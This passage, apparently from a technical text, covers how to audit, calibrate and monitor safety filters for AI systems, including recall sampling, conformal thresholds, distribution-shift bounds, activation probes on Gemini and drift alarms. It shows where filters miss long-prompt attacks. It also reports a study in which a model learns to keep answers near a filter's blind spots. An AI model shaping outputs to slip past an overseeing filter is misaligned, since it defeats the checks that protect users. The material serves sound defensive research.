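An audit can find more violations with the same number of labels if it samples more heavily where violations are likely. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that the Act's accuracy requirement should mean precision and recall, and they recommend stratified sampling as an affordable way to measure recall. A classifier scores the allowed items, the tester sorts them into groups (strata) by score, and people label a random sample from each. The tester then multiplies the violation rate in each stratum's sample by the stratum's size and adds the results to estimate the total number of missed violations.

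A poor scoring classifier makes the strata less useful but does not bias the estimate, because people supply the final labels. In a simulation on 1.7 million news-site comments, a crude keyword filter was nearly 95 percent accurate but had a recall of 33 percent. Toxic comments made up 4.1 percent of the comments it let through. The best stratified design needed about half as many labels as random sampling to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value.

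The gain depends on how the tester divides the labels. For the most precise estimate, the number of labels in a stratum should be proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p)),

where N is the number of items in the stratum and p its violation rate. The table applies this to the 999,000 allowed exchanges, with a budget of 3,000 labels and invented violation rates.

| Filter score | Exchanges | Violation rate | Misses | Labels in proportion to size | Labels by the formula |
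|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 6 | 265 |
| Middle | 47,000 | 0.1% | 47 | 141 | 905 |
| Low | 950,000 | 0.001% | about 10 | 2,853 | 1,830 |

There are about 157 misses, so recall is 85 percent. Estimating the number of misses from a simple random sample of 3,000 would give a standard error of about 228, which is larger than the number of misses. Allocating the sample by the formula reduces the standard error to about 90.

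In practice, nobody knows the rates in advance. Wei and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample in each stratum, then adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item to each so that no estimated violation rate is zero. A small pilot helps little when violations are very rare. With 100 pilot labels per stratum, the middle and low strata would probably both show no violations, so their estimated rates would be the same. The formula would then assign about 95 percent of the budget to the low stratum, almost as plain random sampling does. The halving of labels at a violation rate of 4.1 percent therefore doesn't carry over to 0.016 percent unless the tester already knows roughly where the violations are.

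Stratifying can also weaken the guarantee even as it improves the estimate. If none of the 1,830 labels in the low stratum is a violation, the upper bound for that stratum alone is about 1,550 misses, compared with 997 for the plain audit of everything. When an audit finds no violations, the worst case is that every miss lies in the stratum sampled at the lowest rate. Without assumptions about what the scores mean, no allocation then gives a better bound than sampling each stratum in proportion to its size.

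The danger is greatest when a filter's mistakes have confident scores. Sandoval and Topcu found that the violations their classifiers missed often had confident "safe" scores, which are little help in locating the errors. If the low stratum held 285 misses instead of about 10, recall would be 68 percent, yet 58 percent of audits of this size would find none of those misses. A tester can reduce the risk by forming strata from something other than the filter's score, such as another model's verdict. In all twelve of Sandoval and Topcu's comparisons, a probe that used the classifier's internal activations caught more of the missed violations than one that used only its score.

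Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual inputs. The tester gives each input its own chance of selection, higher where a violation seems likely, and weights each violation found by one divided by that chance. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested such a weighted sample on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. The researchers drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten score groups and repeated this 1,000 times. The spread of the recall estimate was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

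The weights make the estimate unstable when one stratum is very large. In the worked example, each label in the low stratum stands for 519 exchanges, so a single violation there would lower the estimated recall from about 86 to 57 percent. For this reason, *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a system for building image classifiers quickly, stratified by score but left out the weights. The resulting test set is balanced and has plenty of hard cases, but it cannot be used to estimate how often the classifier is wrong in ordinary use. An audit of a safety filter needs that estimate, so it needs the weights even though they make the result less stable.

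### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

Sampling can set a filter's threshold as well as test it. Conformal calibration does so with a limit on misses, and needs only a set of known hazards that played no part in training. (A hazard is an input that the filter ought to block.) To limit the miss probability to 1 percent with 199 hazards:

1. Run the filter on all 199 and record its scores, where a higher score means more dangerous.
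2. Multiply the permitted miss probability by the number of hazards plus one, and round down: 0.01 × 200 = 2.
3. Sort the scores and take the second-lowest as the threshold.
4. Block every input that scores at or above it.

The proof is a counting argument. If a new hazard and the 199 old ones all come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. It escapes only if it scores below the threshold, which puts it in one of the two lowest places, and the chance of that is 2 in 200, or 1 percent. With fewer than 99 old hazards, the calculation in step 2 rounds down to zero, and the method cannot give a 1 percent limit.

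The 1 percent is an average over both the new hazard and the draw of the 199. A filter built from one particular draw has a fixed miss rate, which may be higher or lower. If the scores have no ties, this rate has about a 41 percent chance of exceeding 1 percent and about a 9 percent chance of exceeding 2 percent. By the zero-failure bound, a builder who wants 95 percent confidence that this particular filter misses at most 1 percent can instead use the lowest score among 299 hazards.

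The conformal guarantee holds even if the filter is poor. If the filter's scores were random, the threshold would still let through 1 percent of hazards, but it would also block about 99 percent of harmless inputs. A better classifier gets the same limit on misses with fewer false blocks, so the guarantee means little unless the false-block rate is also reported.

The argument requires the old and new hazards to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any set of scores. If the new hazards tend to be harder than the old ones, a new one is more likely to rank at the bottom, and the limit no longer holds. A sample of 199 paraphrases of a few prompts also fails this requirement, because it is not representative of future hazards.

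### Two tests on simulated machines

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, show how much the downside of the same conformal limit can vary. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a maze where a block may be in the way. The planner relies on a world model, a network that condenses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the list will change. A filter rejects pushes that look likely to end in a collision.

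The researchers compared filters that read three latents: the world model's own, one from a world model trained partly on safety labels, and one from a network trained only on safety labels. They calibrated each filter to a 2 percent limit using 598 hazards, one from each simulated run to avoid counting related hazards twice.

| Latent the filter reads | Hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Hazards due to the block accepted |
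|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 30.2% | 15.3% |
| World model with safety training | 2.1% | 31.8% | 11.6% |
| Separate safety network | 2.1% | 16.1% | 2.9% |

All three accept about 2 percent of hazards, as the theory predicts, but the separate safety network refuses about half as many safe actions. The last column matters more, because most hazards in the maze involve walls and a filter can therefore meet the overall limit while doing badly on the block. Mootz and colleagues checked this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, where the same push was safe in one scene and a hazard in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model classified both scenes the same way in every pair, because its latent no longer represented the block. Setting a limit for one class of hazard requires calibrating separately on enough examples of that class.

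Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) encountered a different problem in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, because a filter changes the situations it will later face. They simulated a car overtaking another with oncoming traffic. A basic controller drove the car, and a learned filter handed control to a safer policy when it predicted danger. They measured how far each filter overestimated safety on 10,000 states, then subtracted a margin from its estimates. A larger margin makes the filter take over earlier, in states unlike those used for calibration, so the two sets of states may no longer be exchangeable.

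In 50 trials, the basic controller alone crashed or left the road 46 percent of the time. Five filters that differed only in their random starting weights cut this to between 2 and 22 percent. The filter with the largest safety margin failed most often, perhaps because it took over in situations that were rare in its safer policy's training. An ensemble that switched to whichever filter's policy looked safest failed in 2 of 50 trials, and the best single filter failed in 1, which is too small a difference to show which is better. The ensemble's practical advantage is that the builder doesn't need to know in advance which of the five filters is bad.

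Tabbara and colleagues deal with the changed situations by testing the whole finished system. They freeze it, run it from fresh random starting points and count the trips that fail. Each trip is then one draw, whatever the filter does along the way, so the binomial bound applies again. With 2 failures in 50 trips, the upper bound on the failure rate is 12 percent.

### Tuning on the test set

All these guarantees assume that the filter was final before the tester saw the test data. Suppose a builder tries 20 versions on one test set, each just over the permitted error rate and each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If their results were independent, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one passes.

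The usual correction divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of versions tested. With 20 versions and no errors in n labeled samples, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 3/n to about 6/n, so comparing 20 filters takes about twice as many labels as testing one for the same bound.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, applied this correction to language models that act as filters, where the builder can change only the written instructions. They generated 20 sets of instructions from training data and tested all 20 on separate data. Of the sets shown to meet a limit on missed attacks, they kept the one that allowed the most harmless inputs. In 4 of 12 settings, none of the 20 could meet the limit with the required confidence. In the other 8, the chosen instructions also stayed within the limit on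 data that had not been used before.

Correcting for the number of versions isn't enough if the builder looks at the test results and writes the next version in response. Each look reveals information about those particular test cases, and the filter gradually comes to fit them. Jawad and colleagues limit how much the builder learns by hiding most of the result. Their program first calculates a cautious upper bound on the miss rate from the training data. If the protected test data support a smaller one, it reports only the training figure. Otherwise it reports a rounded result and counts the disclosure against a fixed budget, and the search stops when the budget runs out.

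This search found acceptable instructions in all 12 settings. In one setting with a 10 percent limit on missed attacks, where the fixed set of 20 had failed, the search produced instructions that missed 1 percent of attacks and allowed 78 percent of harmless inputs. Most builders will find it simpler to tune on one set of labels and keep another for a single final test.

Choosing among candidates with the same data that produced them can also lose most of the possible gain in coverage. Priye and colleagues simulated grouping policy categories so that guarantees would cover the most traffic. Planning with the true error rates covered 15.7 percentage points more traffic than a simple rule, but picking the grouping that looked best on noisy estimates gained only 0.5 points. In a separate set of simulations, using half of the planning data to propose groupings and the other half to choose among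 them gained 6 points.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation and other life-critical fields often require failure rates far lower than those in these examples. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. At that rate, the system would fail about once every 10 billion hours on average, so testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one failure in a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A reliable estimate would take even longer because it requires more than one failure.

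The two NASA researchers also reject shortcuts such as repairing each fault that testing reveals and extrapolating from the improvement. In an earlier experiment that they analyse, one program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last fault to repair would take about 340,000 years. There is also no guarantee that a trend seen at high failure rates continues at very low ones.

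Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But when other researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing whether failures are independent at very low rates takes as long as testing the system itself. A pair of learned filters may also fail together, especially if both learned from the same labels.

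Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough. They set this exception aside because real-time systems receive inputs much faster and usually take longer to check. A small network that imitates a computable rule is easier to test than the systems they had in mind. At one decision a second, their requirement allows about 3 errors in 100 trillion decisions, and a zero-failure test needs about 100 trillion comparisons. If each comparison takes 100 microseconds, 1,000 processors could finish in about four months. But the test inputs would have to follow the distribution met in flight, and nobody knows that distribution well enough to vouch for events so rare. If the rule is a finite table, checking every entry is easier and avoids this problem.

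Others have reached less absolute conclusions. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Both positions are compatible with Butler and Finelli's, since all three allow that moderate failure rates can be measured.

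For a text filter, testing can become impractical at much less extreme rates. The chatbot service described earlier, whose owner could not survive a million-dollar loss, needed a filter that misses at most about 0.14 percent of the costliest violations. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the filter would have to block about 2,100 such violations without missing any. The service receives about 36 a year, so collecting enough real ones would take nearly 60 years. Its testers would have to write most of the examples themselves, and the bound would then apply only to violations like the ones they wrote.

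## When the inputs change

A filter's disagreement rate can rise several times over when its inputs change, even if the filter and the rule stay the same. The first ACAS Xu network in the earlier comparison agrees with its table on 97.76 percent of states that need no action and 57.44 percent of the rest. If 95 percent of states need no action, overall agreement is 95.7 percent. If the aircraft moves to busier airspace, where only half the states need no action, overall agreement falls to 0.5 × 97.76 + 0.5 × 57.44, or 77.6 percent. Disagreement rises from 4.3 to 22.4 percent because the aircraft meets more of the states where the network often disagrees with the table.

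A tester who knows the new mix can repeat this calculation if the rates within each group stay the same, but they may change. The states that need a manoeuvre include easy cases and near-ties between two advisories, and busier airspace could increase the share of near-ties. The network would then do worse on states that need a manoeuvre, and those states would also be more common.

### How much disagreement can grow

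Suppose that no input becomes more than W times as likely as it was during the test. Each input on which filter and rule differ then adds at most W times as much to the disagreement rate as before, so

d_new ≤ W × d_old.

In the ACAS Xu example, manoeuvre states become ten times as likely, so the bound is 42.6 percent, nearly twice the actual figure. The bound would be exact only if every disagreement occurred in the states whose share grew most.

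The bound is useless once W reaches 1/d_old, because it then allows disagreement on every input. For this network, that happens when W is about 23.5. A filter that disagrees with its rule on 1 input in 10,000 would still disagree on at most 1 percent of inputs when W is 100. A larger problem is that nobody knows W for most real shifts. Almost every long message is unique, so its probability before and after a shift is impossible to estimate, and W is infinite if the shift introduces any input that could not have occurred in the test.

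A tester can limit the effect of new kinds of input on the bound by treating them separately. If they make up a share s of the new traffic, and the bound W × d_old holds for the rest, total disagreement is at most W × d_old + s. For example, if a service opens to a new language that accounts for 5 percent of its messages, the bound rises by 5 percentage points until someone tests the filter in that language.

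### Bounds from unlabelled inputs

Unlabelled inputs from the new distribution are usually plentiful, and they can give a sharper bound. The classic result comes from Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It considers a family of classifiers that includes the filter, and ignores any change in the inputs that no pair of classifiers in the family would register. The bound is

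d_new(F, R) ≤ d_old(F, R) + D + b.

The term D is the largest change, between old and new inputs, in how much any two classifiers in the family disagree with each other. The term b is the lowest total disagreement with the rule, across old and new inputs, that any single classifier in the family achieves.

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice, once on the new inputs and once on the old. Let B be the classifier that achieves b. On the new inputs, the filter's disagreement with the rule is at most its disagreement with B plus B's disagreement with the rule. Moving from the new inputs to the old ones changes the disagreement between the filter and B by at most D. On the old inputs, the filter's disagreement with B is at most its disagreement with the rule plus B's disagreement with the rule. Adding these up gives the bound.

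In practice the bound is rarely informative. Computing D requires searching over all pairs of classifiers, and b depends on labels for the new inputs, which the tester doesn't have. D can also be large for reasons unrelated to the filter. If some pair of classifiers agrees on all English messages and differs on all French ones, D is 1 and the bound allows any error rate, even if the filter works equally well in both languages.

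Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, avoid the search over pairs by keeping the filter fixed and varying only a rival classifier C. The disagreement discrepancy between the two is

Δ(F, C) = d_new(F, C) − d_old(F, C).

If the rival were the rule itself, the discrepancy would be exactly the rise in the filter's disagreement rate. Nobody can compute that without new labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a rival to make the discrepancy as large as possible. It learns to agree with the filter on old inputs and to differ from it on new ones. They then assume that

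Δ(F, R) ≤ Δ(F, C),

which means that the true rule departs from the filter on the new inputs no more sharply than the trained rival does.

The rival is deliberately limited to one linear layer, applied either to the features that the filter's network computes or to the network's final scores. Earlier experiments suggested that such a layer can often express something close to the correct labels even after a large shift. This makes the assumption plausible, since the rival is chosen to contradict the filter on new inputs and the rule is not. If even a rival chosen this way cannot match the filter on old inputs while contradicting it on new ones, the filter is probably still accurate.

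With n labelled old inputs and m unlabelled new ones, the full bound adds an allowance for sampling error:

d_new(F, R) ≤ d_old(F, R) + Δ(F, C) + √((n + 4m) ln(1/η) / (2nm)).

The first two terms on the right are measured on samples, and η is the permitted chance that sampling error makes the bound false. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and η at 1 percent, the allowance for sampling error is 3.4 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 11.5 million inputs of each kind, so with smaller samples the method cannot certify that a filter is wrong on fewer than 1 input in 1,000.

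Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image collections with shifts such as new hospitals, new satellite images and changes of artistic style. When computed from the networks' final scores, the bound held in 98.9 percent of cases. Four existing methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs gave an error rate at least as high as the true one in only 12 to 30 percent of cases, and they increasingly overestimated accuracy as the true accuracy fell. The bound was less precise, however, missing the true error rate by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 7 to 11 for the existing methods.

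These figures exclude networks trained to make old and new inputs look alike, a technique called domain-adversarial training. This training removes the differences that a rival needs, so the discrepancy is small whether or not the filter is accurate. For those networks, the bound held in only 75 percent of cases.

The bound also fails if training does not find the strongest rival. A count of disagreements changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training, so researchers substitute a smooth loss. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (December 2025) that common losses can select the wrong rival even with unlimited data. To maximise the discrepancy, the rival should contradict the filter on every input that has become more common. With Rosenfeld and Garg's loss and K possible verdicts, the best-scoring rival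 instead agrees with the filter whenever an input's old frequency is between K/(2K − 2) and 1 times its new frequency. The measured discrepancy is then too small, and the bound may be lower than the true disagreement rate.

For a system with five advisories, like ACAS Xu, the faulty range runs from 0.625 to 1. With two verdicts the range is empty, because its lower end, K/(2K − 2), is also 1. The builder of an allow-or-block filter can therefore use the older loss, which is then equivalent to the corrected loss that Marchant and colleagues propose. With more verdicts, the correction matters. The corrected loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80 percent of 130 combinations of shift and model. But when Marchant and colleagues set the allowed chance of failure very low, the bound failed more often than that with either loss.

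An average slack of 15 points is far too much for a filter that is allowed to miss only 1 percent of violations, so the method is useful in practice for its warnings. If a simple alternative can match the filter on last month's traffic but disagree with it on much of this month's, the builder should collect labels. The inputs on which the two differ are a sensible place to start.

### Short prompts, long prompts

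Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows how badly a filter can fail on a kind of input absent from its training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model processes a prompt, which takes far less compute than having a second language model check the prompt.

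The training data contained short attacks, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, ordinary harmless prompts, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The researchers left out long prompts, partly because their activations take up so much storage. They chose thresholds on a separate validation set of short attacks and ordinary harmless prompts. The test then added long prompts. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens and combined a coding request with whole software repositories. In the long attacks, a harmful request came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

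| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest token score from each of 20 scorers, summed | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over any 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
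| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The failures result from how each probe combines token scores. A linear probe averages the scores of all tokens, so a 100-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only 1/9,000 of the average. An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens still outweigh them. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances for a harmless token to score highly. The researchers' preferred design computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so a single odd token has less influence and a short attack can still be detected.

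Training on long prompts also solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost. The window design achieved similar results when trained only on short prompts, which is encouraging for builders who can anticipate a shift but cannot afford to train on it. They still need a test set that contains the shift, because results on short prompts did not clearly separate the two designs. The attention probe missed 10.0 percent of short attacks, and the window design missed 8.6 percent.

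The two designs also have similar overall scores. Kramár and colleagues combined all the error rates into a weighted average that counts a false block on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. The attention probe scored 3.5 percent and the window design 2.6 percent, although the probe missed 88 percent of long attacks and the window design missed 3 percent.

Training on a kind of input did not guarantee good results on it. The window design missed 26 percent of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data contained such conversations. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation set. Other versions often did much better on the test set, but the researchers could not identify them using a validation set of short prompts.

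### Familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks

It is harder to say how much an off-the-shelf text filter loses on data from an unfamiliar source. Sandoval and Topcu compared three safety classifiers with the human labels on two public datasets:

| Classifier | Agreement on WildGuardMix | Agreement on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 98.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 95.0% | 89.2% |
| Beaver | 90.3% | 81.3% |

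WildGuard, which was trained on part of WildGuardMix, drops by 7 points when tested on PKU-SafeRLHF instead. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver, which were not trained on WildGuardMix, drop by 6 and 9 points, so WildGuard's drop may not be due to unfamiliar data. PKU-SafeRLHF may be harder, or its annotators may have used a different standard for harm. Anyone who tests a filter on a new dataset should test other filters on it too, because one filter's drop doesn't separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

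A clearer gap appears when the policy includes a clause the classifier never learned. Under Sandoval and Topcu's policy, an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request is a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver were not trained on that clause, and on PKU-SafeRLHF their recall on it was about 12 points lower than on the clauses they were trained to enforce.

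### Whether a guarantee survives the shift

Priye and colleagues studied what happens to a statistical guarantee when the inputs change. They used a system that sorts requests to a digital assistant into 150 types and acts only when it is confident. They set its thresholds so that at least 90 percent of its actions would be correct, then raised the share of requests that belong to none of the 150 types.

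When such requests reached 30 percent of traffic, precision fell to 75.3 percent. Resampling the calibration data to match the new mix brought precision back to 93.5 percent, but the system could then act on only 45.5 percent of requests. This required knowing the new mix exactly. When the researchers estimated the mix from unlabelled requests, the system acted on 68.7 percent of requests with a precision of 86.7 percent, below the promised 90.

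Another simulation kept the requests looking the same but made some previously correct answers wrong. Resampling by input cannot help here because the inputs have not changed. When 5 percent of confident correct answers became errors, new labels restored precision to 91.3 percent, with the system acting on about half of requests. At 10 percent, no run produced a guarantee, which is expected because the shift alone uses up all the permitted error.

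If a filter and its rule both receive the complete input, and neither changes, they cannot start to disagree on an input where they used to agree. The second kind of shift can still arise when the policy changes, or when the rule uses information the filter doesn't receive, such as an account's history. It can also appear to arise if a tester tracks only broad categories and the messages within a category change. Unlabelled data cannot reveal a change in the policy, so some labelling has to continue for as long as the filter is in use. Even then, labelling a small share of traffic may be slow to reveal a problem. Priye and colleagues' monitor, which labelled 5 percent of requests, detected a 2.5 percent shift of this kind only 11.3 percent of the time within 2,000 checks.

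### Shift that the filter causes

A filter can change its own inputs, as Tabbara and colleagues showed in their overtaking simulation. The effect is especially direct in ACAS Xu, where the previous advisory helps determine the next one.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how errors can compound when this happens. Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε in the states that the original controller would visit. Its first error may take it to a state that the controller never reaches, where its training tells it nothing and it may err at every remaining step. Over T steps, the expected number of errors can then be as high as

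ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2.

With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 100 steps, the worst-case figure is about 5 errors, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later states. The worst case requires a system that never recovers, and many controllers steer back towards familiar states. But measuring disagreement only on the original controller's states doesn't reveal whether a system recovers. The tester has to let the filter run, record the states it reaches, and apply the reference rule to them. This is practical when a computer can evaluate the rule.

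A text filter changes its own inputs because people reword the messages it blocks. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people each send one message that violates the policy, and the filter misses 10 percent of them. The 900 people it blocks each reword their message once, and the filter misses 30 percent of the reworded versions. In all, 370 people get through, and the miss rate across the 1,900 messages is 19.5 percent. A test on traffic from before the filter's launch would have given 10 percent. The people who reword may not be trying to defeat the filter, since many will assume that it misunderstood them. The builder could collect examples of rewordings through a small trial launch.

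The model behind an output filter can shift the inputs too, if its developer trains it with the filter in mind. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training a model to avoid being blocked tends to push its answers to just below the blocking threshold, where the filter is least reliable. Let t be the filter's estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe, u the value of the answer to the user, and c the cost of blocking a safe answer. If the harm of showing an unsafe answer counts as 1, the expected value is

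- u − t if the filter shows the answer;
- −c × (1 − t) if the filter blocks it.

For a fixed u, the value of a shown answer falls as t rises towards the threshold, and the value of a blocked answer rises as t moves above it, because the block is more likely to be right. Among both shown and blocked answers, those nearest the threshold therefore have the lowest value. Ball and Haupt reward the model for being useful and for staying away from the threshold in either direction, so the model loses little reward for a clearly unsafe answer that the filter is sure to block.

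They trained four models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in this way, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. A judge model scored the harmfulness of the responses, and the average score fell for all four models. For one with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 0.19 to 0.04. Helpfulness rose slightly for three models and fell slightly for the largest, though that drop could be due to chance. When they removed the reward for usefulness, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything.

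Ball and Haupt's results are for the combined system. They did not measure whether the filter agreed with its policy more often. They also treat a score far from the threshold as reliable, but Sandoval and Topcu found that classifiers often miss violations while giving them confidently safe scores. A model that learns to seek such scores could learn to produce those violations. Retraining the model also changes the answers that reach the filter, so the builder should measure the filter's fidelity again after each new version.

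### Alarms that need no labels

Sandoval and Topcu designed a system that watches for drift (shift during use) and then tries to repair the damage. It relies on estimating whether each of the classifier's verdicts is wrong. Because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless, they train a separate probe for each type of verdict. Both probes use the classifier's internal activations and are trained on examples labelled under the deployer's policy. If a probe estimates that a verdict has less than a one-half chance of being correct, the system reverses it.

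Separate probes worked better than a single shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the reversals caught 29 to 81 percent of the violations the classifier had missed. The share of harmless items blocked fell in three of the six combinations and rose in the other three, by up to 7 percentage points.

The monitor also uses these estimates to raise an alarm when the inputs change. For each of the two verdicts, it counts how often the estimated chance of being correct falls below 0.5 and how often it falls below 0.95, giving four counts. Each count feeds a cumulative sum, which rises when low estimates are more frequent than normal and falls otherwise. If low estimates normally occur at rate p₀ and the monitor is set to detect a rise to p₁, each low estimate adds ln(p₁/p₀) to the sum. Any other item adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative, but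 the sum never goes below zero.

With rates of 5 and 8 percent, for example, a low estimate adds 0.47 and any other item subtracts 0.032. In normal traffic the total drifts down by about 0.007 per item. If the rate rises to 8 percent, the total climbs by about 0.008 per item until it crosses the alarm threshold. A small but persistent change therefore eventually sets off the alarm, while a brief cluster of low estimates usually does not.

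The test used Llama Guard 3 on traffic drawn from WildGuardMix. Sandoval and Topcu left ten categories of harm, including fraud, defamation, disinformation and violence, out of the probes' training. Each run started with 2,000 ordinary items, then mixed in one held-out category at a rate that rose steadily to 30 percent over the next 19,000. They did ten runs per category, and the alarm sounded in all 100 runs. The median alarm came when the new category had reached 11.5 percent of traffic. On that schedule, this was about 7,300 items after the rise began, including about 420 from the new category.

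All those alarms came from the counts for "safe" verdicts, because the new categories mostly produced missed violations. To test whether the monitor also detects wrongful blocks, the researchers assembled two streams of harmless items that the classifier blocks. The monitor detected both in all ten runs, at a median of 5.7 percent of traffic.

A much simpler monitor, which compares the distribution of the classifier's scores in recent traffic with that in normal traffic, did almost as well. It also detected all 100 shifts, at a median rate of 13.4 percent. It gave no false alarms in 90 runs on unchanged traffic, where Sandoval and Topcu's monitor gave 14 false alarms. An operator might well prefer the simpler monitor if every alarm leads to hundreds of new labels.

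Training a rival model to agree with the filter on old inputs and disagree on new ones can also help detect harmful shifts. If the rival disagrees on unusually many new inputs, the shift is probably harmful. Marchant and colleagues tested this on medical records with five grades of heart disease. They scored the method on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of harmful shifts from ordinary variation. With 10 new records, it scored 0.91 using their corrected loss and 0.82 using an older one. With 50 records, both scores were nearly perfect.

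### What the repairs achieved

When Sandoval and Topcu's alarm sounds, people label 300 fresh items from current traffic, and the system refits its two probes without changing the classifier. Another 300 labelled items serve as a test. The repair passes if recall is no more than 5 percentage points below its level before the drift and the false-block rate is no more than 5 points above its own. If the repair fails, the labellers add 300 more items and the system tries again, up to four times. One episode therefore uses at most 1,500 labels.

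Within this budget, 79 of the 100 episodes ended in a successful repair, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600. With all the available labelled data, 87 episodes succeeded and the other 13 never passed.

"Repaired" means only that the system passed this test. In 44 of the 79 successes, the refitted probes had higher recall than the old ones on the same test items. Recall was the same in 27 and lower in 8. The median improvement was 1.4 points. Many of the old probes must have been close to the standard already, so the labelling that followed the alarm changed little.

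The test is also imprecise. With 300 items, of which perhaps 50 are violations, the measured recall has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the tolerance. Sandoval and Topcu examined one episode that had failed at every attempt. They fine-tuned the classifier itself on 480 labels, which raised its recall by about 6 points but also raised its false-block rate from 4.7 to 7.5 percent. With refitted probes added, the fine-tuned version met the standard on a larger test of 2,820 items in all five training runs. The original classifier with refitted probes also met the standard on the larger test, so the episode had failed because its test was too small, and the fine-tuning may have been unnecessary.

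### What the monitor cannot see

The average of the probes' error estimates matches the true disagreement rate only if the probes are well calibrated on current traffic. Drift can ruin that calibration, so the estimates are least reliable when traffic is changing, which is when they matter most. The monitor responds to changes in its four counts, so it will miss a new kind of violation if the probes score it like ordinary traffic and the counts stay level.

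Repeated drift created another way for the monitor to miss a shift. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences in which a new category arrived after each successful repair. The system completed twelve repairs in total, and three sequences ended when a repair failed. In the other two, the last category to arrive, fraud in one case and material harm in the other, set off no alarm. After each repair the monitor treats the current mix as normal, and by then the earlier categories made up 54 and 43 percent of the traffic, so the extra violations no longer stood out. Without an alarm there were no new labels, so the researchers could not tell whether the missed shift had done any harm.

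A modest random audit on a fixed schedule covers part of this gap, because it produces labels whether or not an alarm has sounded. The drift in these experiments was artificial, with one category at a time growing at a constant pace, and Sandoval and Topcu have not tested the system on drift in live traffic. The system also needs access to the classifier's internal activations, so it cannot be used with filters available only through a company's interface.

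### Correcting the margin at every step

A controller gets feedback much sooner than a text filter does, so it can adjust while it runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this feedback to correct a learned filter whose predictions become unreliable in new conditions. The filter predicts how safe the machine will be after a proposed action, and hands control to a safer policy if the prediction is too low. One step later, it calculates an updated safety value from what the machine observes. The error for that step is the amount by which the original prediction exceeded the updated value.

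The method, called adaptive conformal filtering, keeps a record of these errors and subtracts a margin from each new prediction. It sets the margin so that only a share a_t of past errors exceed it. After each step, it updates that share:

a_(t+1) = a_t + g × (a − e_t).

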